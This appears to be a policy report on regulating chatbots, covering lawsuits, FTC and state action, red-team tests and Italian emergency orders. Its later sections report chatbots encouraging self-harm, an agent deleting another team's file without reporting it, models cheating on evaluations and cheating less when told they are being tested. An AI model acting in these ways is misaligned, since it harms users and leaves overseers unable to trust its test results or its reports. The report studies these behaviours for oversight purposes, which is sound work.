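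A case-control study might separate these possibilities, but nobody holds all the records it would need. Companies know who used a chatbot and for how long, but they seldom learn that a user has died. Coroners and health authorities record deaths without knowing whether the person had used a chatbot. Joining the two sets of records would require a court order or a law, and strict protection for users' conversations, which are some of the most private writing people do.

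Regulators can act on some problems without that study. Base rates matter for judging whether chatbots cause deaths in general, but much less when a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager to hide his feelings from his parents. That reply is a defect whether or not chatbot users die more often than other people, and a regulator can reasonably require the company to fix it. The FTC reasoned similarly in the tractor case, when it found a missing warning unfair despite a tiny accident rate.

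### Studies of benefit and harm

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that clinicians built for treatment. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to give therapy. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among Therabot users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety, considerably more than on the waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make the treatment look more effective. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in. In another study that JCOTS describes, improvements from mental-health chatbots were visible after two months but negligible after three.

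Few people use anything like Therabot. In a British survey of teenagers about AI companions, cited in the same report, 78 per cent named ChatGPT as their preferred companion. RAND and Harvard researchers estimated that 5.4 million young Americans, about one in eight, had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Most of the users surveyed said the advice had helped, though people can find advice helpful without getting better.

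In the largest long trial of ordinary chatbot use, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but neither had much consistent effect. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but this may be because lonelier people chose to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made people better or worse off.

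The evidence is firmer for one suspected mechanism, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In a 2026 experiment described by JCOTS, researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those who received uncritical affirmation found that later conversations with humans took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Because the assignment was random, earlier loneliness cannot explain the result. The experiment was far too small to study whether flattery leads to suicide.

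The most detailed evidence on severe harm comes from another 2026 study in the same report. Researchers read more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10 per cent. It encouraged thoughts of violence against other people in a third of cases. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so the rates of harmful replies could be much lower for ordinary users. The figures are still more informative than a lawyer's excerpts, because the researchers counted the good replies as well as the bad ones.

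Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts are anecdotal evidence of the same quality as the lawsuits, since they come from willing, lonely, long-term users describing their own past. A regulator who takes the lawsuits seriously has to take these accounts seriously too.

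JCOTS finds little evidence that chatbot design causes harm across the population, but recommends legislation anyway. It argues that documented injuries to individuals have been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products, and that companies will not produce the missing evidence unless a law makes them. The first argument is less convincing than the second. Individual injuries can justify fixing the failure that caused them, but choosing between a warning, a design duty and an age limit requires some idea of how many people each would help and harm.

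### The FTC's study of seven companies

The FTC opened its study on 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. The FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

Much of the information the orders demand is missing from the lawsuits. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires monthly user numbers for each age group, which would provide denominators for calculating rates of harm. It also requires the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of users' daily time. The 95th percentile could be the most useful, since the lawsuits describe very heavy users and an average would conceal them. The companies must also list every safeguard they considered, say whether they adopted it, and explain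 why if they did not. They must answer under oath, so a company that rejected a suicide safeguard because it reduced the time people spent chatting would have to disclose that reason.

The study will not settle whether chatbots cause deaths, because the companies can report how many users they flagged but cannot supply a comparison group of non-users or a record of who later died. The FTC will publish confidential data only in aggregated or anonymous form, so outside researchers may not get enough detail to study the question themselves.

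Ferguson told MLex that studies of this kind usually take about five years. He chose a small number of firms to speed this one up, because he did not want to describe an industry that had changed by the time the report came out. Even so, a report in 2027 will appear two years after the orders and describe models that many people no longer use.

In December 2025, the FTC reversed its order against the AI writing assistant Rytr, which Ferguson had originally dissented from. The reversal reflects a similar caution about acting on potential misuse. MLex describes it as part of a retreat from policing AI tools for what people might do with them, in favour of false-advertising cases, such as one against a company that sold "the world's first robot lawyer".

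If the FTC applied the Rytr reasoning to companion chatbots, it would need more than dangerous replies to watchdog groups posing as teenagers before it acted. But a dangerous reply reaches a vulnerable person as soon as the chatbot writes it, whereas a fake review does no harm until a customer posts it. The families also allege injuries that have already happened. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT is weaker than Rytr's position too, because safeguards are meant to protect users like him, a suicidal 16-year-old. The FTC has not ruled out action, and its 2026 demands for records of safety incidents are separate from the 6(b) study.

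### Four state laws compared

States acted without waiting for the FTC. In the first seven months of 2026, legislatures in 34 states considered around 100 chatbot bills, and 16 became law, according to JCOTS. Four laws from 2025 show how differently states responded to much the same evidence.

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must say they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information | State consumer-protection agency |
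| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not make therapeutic decisions | State licensing agency |
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companies must have a suicide protocol, keep sexual material from known minors and remind them every three hours to take a break | Injured users, through their own lawsuits |

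SB 243 has been the most influential of these state laws. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies that offer one must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring at-risk users to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington have since modeled proposals on it, though most states leave enforcement to the attorney general.

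These duties impose little burden if chatbots turn out to be harmless, because a helpline referral and a reminder to take a break are minor annoyances for someone who needs neither. The law's critics mostly think it is too weak. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won exemptions, including for video games and smart speakers. JCOTS warns that the exemptions may leave some mainstream chatbots uncovered, which would be a serious gap because most teenagers who want a companion choose ChatGPT.

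From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. It does not require them to report how many users they have, so California will not be able to calculate a referral rate from these reports. A company with a more sensitive detector will also make more referrals and therefore look more dangerous. A Virginia bill that did not pass, SB 796, would have produced better evidence by requiring companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency they knew their chatbot was linked to.

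Illinois went much further than California by banning AI therapy, and the loss of support matters most there. People who cannot afford a therapist, or who live far from one, may now be unable to get a product like Therabot, which is supported by a randomised trial. They can still confide in ChatGPT, which was not designed to provide treatment. Defenders of the ban can reply that few therapy apps have been through a trial, and that people in crisis are badly placed to tell the good ones from the rest. Utah responded more cautiously to the same uncertainty by allowing mental-health chatbots but regulating their disclosures and use of data.

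California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in October 2025, when he signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought it might amount to a total ban for minors, since no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never write something harmful.

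In November 2025, Character.AI chose to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a stricter limit than any in SB 243. Lawsuits and the threat of legislation probably influenced this decision more than any finding about teenagers' mental health.

A White House executive order of December 2025 also explains some of the states' emphasis on children. It discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child-safety protections. JCOTS, however, found documented harm among both adults and minors. A law written around minors may do nothing for a lonely 40-year-old who has begun to believe a chatbot's delusional claims.

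### The federal bill and its age checks

MLex reported that in April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots, though members acknowledged it would be hard to pass. MLex's description matches Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act. In August JCOTS still listed that bill as introduced, and neither chamber had passed it.

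The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require companies to verify every user's age. An adult would have to prove their age before telling a chatbot about an abusive marriage, for example. Australia's age limit raises the same privacy problem, but a leaked list of people who talk to a companion chatbot could be far more damaging than a list of Instagram users, especially if someone could connect the names to the conversations. Companies could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by using outside firms that confirm a person's age without passing on their identity. Less intrusive methods make more mistakes. OpenAI already estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 from how they behave, and an adult it wrongly identifies as a minor has to accept a restricted version or prove their age.

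The bill would probably face a First Amendment challenge too. A company could argue that its chatbot's output is the company's own speech, a question the judge in Garcia's case left open. Users could argue that the ban violates their constitutional right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine can speak. If a court treated the ban as a restriction on content, the government would have to meet the standard that California's video game law failed, with weaker evidence than California had. Duties to refer suicidal users to a helpline, or to stop sending guilt-inducing messages when users try to leave, would be easier to defend because they would not prevent anyone from talking to a chatbot.

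Another bill, the KIDS Act, has got further and passed the House of Representatives. This broad bill on children's online safety would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, direct them to crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. A third proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health while blocking state laws on the same subjects. The study is a good idea, but the combination resembles the cigarette labelling law of 1965, which gave tobacco companies a mild national rule and stopped states from writing stronger ones.

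### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can use existing law on trade practices to act without waiting for new studies. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to JCOTS, the suit claims that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. Ferguson told MLex that he respected Florida's decision to sue but would not yet do the same.

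On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. Among other things, the states also object that OpenAI rated its app as suitable for children aged 12 or 13 and over, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking.

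The Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide, but a state that sues for deception can cite his case, and others like it, as evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger while it advertised safety. Pennsylvania has even less to prove in the case it filed against Character.AI in May. It can use the transcript to show that a character called Emilie presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, without any evidence that a patient came to harm.

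OpenAI can argue that a general promise to take safety seriously does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and that it published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Much will depend on what its employees wrote to each other before they released each model. The states can demand those messages in the lawsuits and might obtain them before the FTC publishes its report. All nine state cases were pending in mid-October, so nine courts may judge many of the same statements under different consumer-protection laws.

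## Test reports on chatbots and AI models as evidence

A regulator who wants to know how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager can consult a red-team report instead of waiting for a lawsuit. These reports present the findings of testers who deliberately try to make a product behave harmfully. Advocacy groups publish them on chatbots, while specialist firms, nonprofits and government institutes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

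These tests show what a chatbot can do, but how often ordinary users get a harmful reply also depends on how often their conversations resemble the tester's. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does, and the chatbot fails in half of those. Ordinary users then get a harmful reply in one conversation in 20,000, although the tester correctly reports a failure rate of 50 per cent. Outside testers cannot measure how common such conversations are, because the companies hold the logs.

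### Adults posing as teenagers

*Fake friend* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, with themes of mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, and recorded conversations of up to two hours. *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that each character had 20 set prompts. The researchers also repeated the prompts on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful.

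Associated Press journalists reviewed over three hours of the conversations with ChatGPT. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. It seems right for scorers to classify such a mixed reply as harmful, since a teenager can skip the warning and use the plan. Global News reported that OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations".

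ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, tested Character.AI with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for online safety. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Grooming and sexual exploitation was the largest category, with 296. ParentsTogether Action concluded that the app was unsafe for anyone under 18. However, the report does not count harmless exchanges, so readers cannot calculate what share of the replies was harmful. The testers also chose which characters to talk to. Character.AI said that users had created the celebrity chatbots in the report. The company removed those chatbots, but users could still create others.

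Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, published a broader assessment of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi in April 2025, with psychiatrists from a Stanford laboratory. Its testers posed as teenagers. It judged all three apps an unacceptable risk for minors but did not give a failure rate. The companies behind Replika and Nomi replied that their products were for adults only. That defence depends on the companies keeping teenagers out, and they had not kept out testers posing as teenagers.

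These watchdog groups campaign for stricter rules, so they have a reason to publicise the worst replies. OpenAI had the opposite interest when it reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both sides' figures can be accurate because their tests used different models, prompts and scoring. A regulator could get comparable figures by running both sets of prompts on the same model, with scorers who work for neither side.

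Officials have used such tests. In December 2025, more than 40 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about dangerous chatbot replies, and several of their examples closely resembled exchanges that ParentsTogether had recorded. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. New Mexico ran its own test of Meta's platforms before it won its case against the company. An official investigator can testify about how they set up the account and what they typed, so the evidence is harder to attack than transcripts selected by an advocacy group.

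### What a clean test can rule out

A company may want to use a test in the opposite way, to show that its product is safe. Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

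Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

If ChatGPT had passed all 1,200 trials, its failure rate under the testers' conditions could still have been as high as 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25 per cent. OpenAI's estimate implies that, with ChatGPT's current number of users, 1.8 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each of them has one such conversation a week, ChatGPT handles about 257,000 of these conversations a day. The table shows how many could go wrong each day even after a test with no failures.

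| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 12,850 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 640 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 8 |
| 771,000 | 0.0004% | 1 |

The true number could be zero in every row. A test that finds no harmful replies puts an upper limit on how common they could be, but that limit is high unless the test is very large. No finite test can prove that a chatbot will never write something harmful, which was Newsom's worry about AB 1064.

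The formula also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, and most tests fall short of this. The 1,200 responses came from 60 prompts. If a chatbot tends to handle every repeat of a prompt in the same way, the test provides closer to the evidence of 60 trials than 1,200, and the bound rises to about 5 per cent. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so thousands of short tests without a failure would be poor evidence about how it responds to a teenager who has talked to it every night for months.

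### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Tests of frontier models often concern harms that have not yet happened, so regulators have no incident count to compare with the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. The company raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report.

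METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

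The reason for a low estimate affects how long a regulator can rely on it. Good safeguards might keep protecting the public as models improve, but limited ability protects it only until a more capable model arrives. Testers may struggle to tell when that has happened. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

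METR made a similar complaint about another part of Anthropic's risk reports, which covers whether AI could dangerously speed up research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator who read only the "low" ratings would miss both objections.

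### What evaluators may see and publish

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their text but did neither. Anthropic had, however, left some examples out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Protecting commercial secrets can be a good reason to keep evidence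 from the public, but a regulator could read that evidence in confidence if the law gave it that power.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to act as a check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR's willingness to publish criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it does not merely approve the company's work, but the objection about authority remains because METR cannot compel Anthropic to show it anything.

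Independent evaluators would still face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report good scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether models behave as intended, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for a safe model, whereas auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a profit is.

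### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Most public data on model safety come from the developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. In an example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

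Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, a difference of three runs in a thousand.

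Each score is an average across the scenarios, so it can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would want to know which of the two models it was buying.

Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and publishes every result, which stops a developer from releasing only its good scores. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are realistic or the scoring is fair. A regulator that wanted to rely on the scores could inspect the questions in confidence.

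These scores interest regulators because of an inference that Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The inference has some support in Anthropic research from August, described by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low score is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

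### Whether models behave differently when tested

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, checked this with one added sentence. In a test environment designed to tempt agents to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in a single environment, and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make it look about five times as honest as it is.

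Scores also vary between sets of tests. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10 per cent, whereas Gray Swan gave them the same score. Both results could be right, because the tests tempt the models in different ways. A regulator who set a legal limit of, for example, 5 per cent would have to specify which test counted.

Developers and government testers can see the same improvement in models' behavior and disagree about whether test awareness explains it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) differ on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Improved training could explain the change, as could the models' awareness that they were being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists as one limitation that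 such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Like test awareness, which can make a dangerous model look safe, undetected cheating can distort test results by making a weak model look capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. All five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. NIST, the American standards agency, used software to search its old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it cautions that the software may have missed some.

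### How the law uses test results

In court, test results are most useful in deception cases, partly because a company that has received a watchdog's report can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem. An unfairness case usually also requires other evidence, such as usage data or complaints from real users.

Legislators can use tests more freely because they do not have to prove that anyone broke the law. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider adversarial testing and simulations as well as past harms. They warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible, and a government that waited for incident reports would learn of such a harm too late to prevent it. They also concede that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, which is a reason not to write a specific test score into law for now.

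Proposed safe harbours would protect outside evaluators from legal retaliation. In 2023, for example, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how the group had gathered data for its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but a smaller group might have dropped the research when it was sued.

Some testing requirements are already in force. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They may do it themselves, although a voluntary code of practice asks them to use independent evaluators too, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they may report that none did. In July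 2026 Illinois adopted the independent audits it was still considering when Bommasani and colleagues wrote. Large frontier developers must undergo one every year from 2028.

The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted outsiders to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR a different kind of access, ongoing and similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw, and Gyges objects that METR has none.

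Congress could supply those powers. It has begun to hear directly from evaluators. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026). People still disagree about what the government may do with such information. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts a critic's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under a law like that, the government might be unable to stop a model even if an evaluator found a serious danger before its release.

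## Emergency orders against Replika, ChatGPT and Grok

Regulators in Europe can issue emergency orders that temporarily restrict a named AI product while they are still investigating it. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued one against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and another against ChatGPT eight weeks later. The Garante relied on breaches of privacy law, so it did not have to prove that either chatbot had injured anyone. An official could confirm some of the breaches by filling in a sign-up form.

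### The powers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so an order to stop processing Italians' data effectively shuts it down in Italy.

When a company has its main EU office in one country, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. Other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory, but only for a limited time. OpenAI had no recognised EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could use the ordinary power against it. Two newer laws, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Britain's Online Safety Act, contain emergency powers over online platforms.

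| Power | Who decides | What they need | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, ordinary limitation | National data-protection authority | A breach of data-protection law | No fixed limit |
| GDPR, urgency procedure | An authority that is not in the lead | An urgent need to protect people's rights | Up to three months |
| DSA, interim measures | European Commission | An apparent breach by a very large platform, and a risk of serious damage to users | A set period, renewable |
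| Online Safety Act, interim orders | A court, at the request of the regulator Ofcom | A likely breach, and harm too serious to wait for a full investigation | As the court orders |

The threat of an interim measure can be enough to make a company withdraw a feature. In April 2024 the Commission said it intended to suspend a feature of TikTok Lite that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok withdrew the feature within days and promised in August not to bring it back. The Commission did not need to show that anyone had become addicted, since the missing risk assessment was itself a breach.

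### Replika

The first Italian order came after journalists tested Replika and reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites their articles, as well as app-store reviews in which users complained of unwanted sexual content.

On its own, this was the kind of evidence watchdog groups produce when adults pose as teenagers. But the Garante also checked the app. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and it did not block people who then said they were under age. The age rules were also inconsistent, since the app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while the company's terms banned only children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18.

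The Garante treated these facts as breaches of the GDPR. The privacy policy did not explain how Replika used children's data. Luka, the American company behind the app, also could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for using the data, because Italian law does not let children make that kind of contract. The Garante also thought that an app designed to influence people's moods could increase the risk to fragile users, but it did not have to prove this to justify the order.

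Luka blocked access from Italy. It then added an age check to its registration pages, made users who failed it wait 24 hours before trying again, and rewrote its privacy policy. It asked the Garante to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. The Garante agreed on 22 June, 140 days after the order, but set six conditions. In mid-July, when Italians had been without Replika for more than five months, Luka wrote that it had met the conditions and would reactivate the Italian service later.

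The investigation ended almost two years later with the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which found that on the day of the emergency order, Luka had not properly identified its legal grounds for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had no working age check. Luka had filed no defence on the age check. Even the legal claims in an emergency order can be partly wrong. The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent because it accepted that Replika was not meant for minors.

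The decision also mentions foreign press reports of self-harm associated with Replika. The Garante used these reports to support its view that the breaches were serious, not to establish that Replika had caused the self-harm. The Garante announced a €5 million fine in a press release, *AI*, and Luka has challenged the fine in court.

The new safeguards had obvious flaws. A child could register with a false birth date, change it to the real one afterwards and keep the account. Anyone who failed the age check could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window and entering another email address, even an invented one. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these flaws within 30 days, but it had already allowed the app to return based on the company's promises.

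### ChatGPT

A software fault prompted the ChatGPT order. On 20 March 2023 the fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the fault the same day. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and issued its order on 30 March.

By then it had added wider objections. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings:

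- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

These were mostly gaps in documents and procedures that a regulator could identify from OpenAI's website. They did not explain why the authority acted so urgently. In an Italian online discussion three days after the order, Blengino (2023) complained that the authority's president had signed it alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting, without saying why this case qualified. The criticism is a good one, because OpenAI had already repaired the fault and the other problems had existed since it released ChatGPT four months earlier.

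OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the Garante's members by video on 5 April, and the full panel ratified the president's order on 8 April. Three days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine requirements and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to this use and have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask Italian users for their age. The two later requirements were a plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign.

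OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023), ending a four-week block. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the block led to quick changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and that OpenAI probably would not have made them voluntarily.

The changes made it easier for people to learn what OpenAI did with their data and to opt out. They did much less for children, because the age check accepted whatever age a user typed. Australia's regulator has since told social media platforms that this method is not enough by itself. Privacy law made it easy to find a breach, but the remedies had to address that breach, so none of them would have changed what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal adult.

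### The fine that a court annulled

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, informed people poorly and lacked an age check. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the campaign required in April 2023.

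The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally charged the company. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

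The Garante had tried to avoid this by sending Ireland the ongoing breaches and keeping those it considered finished before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for dividing the case this way. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its EU base before a final decision.

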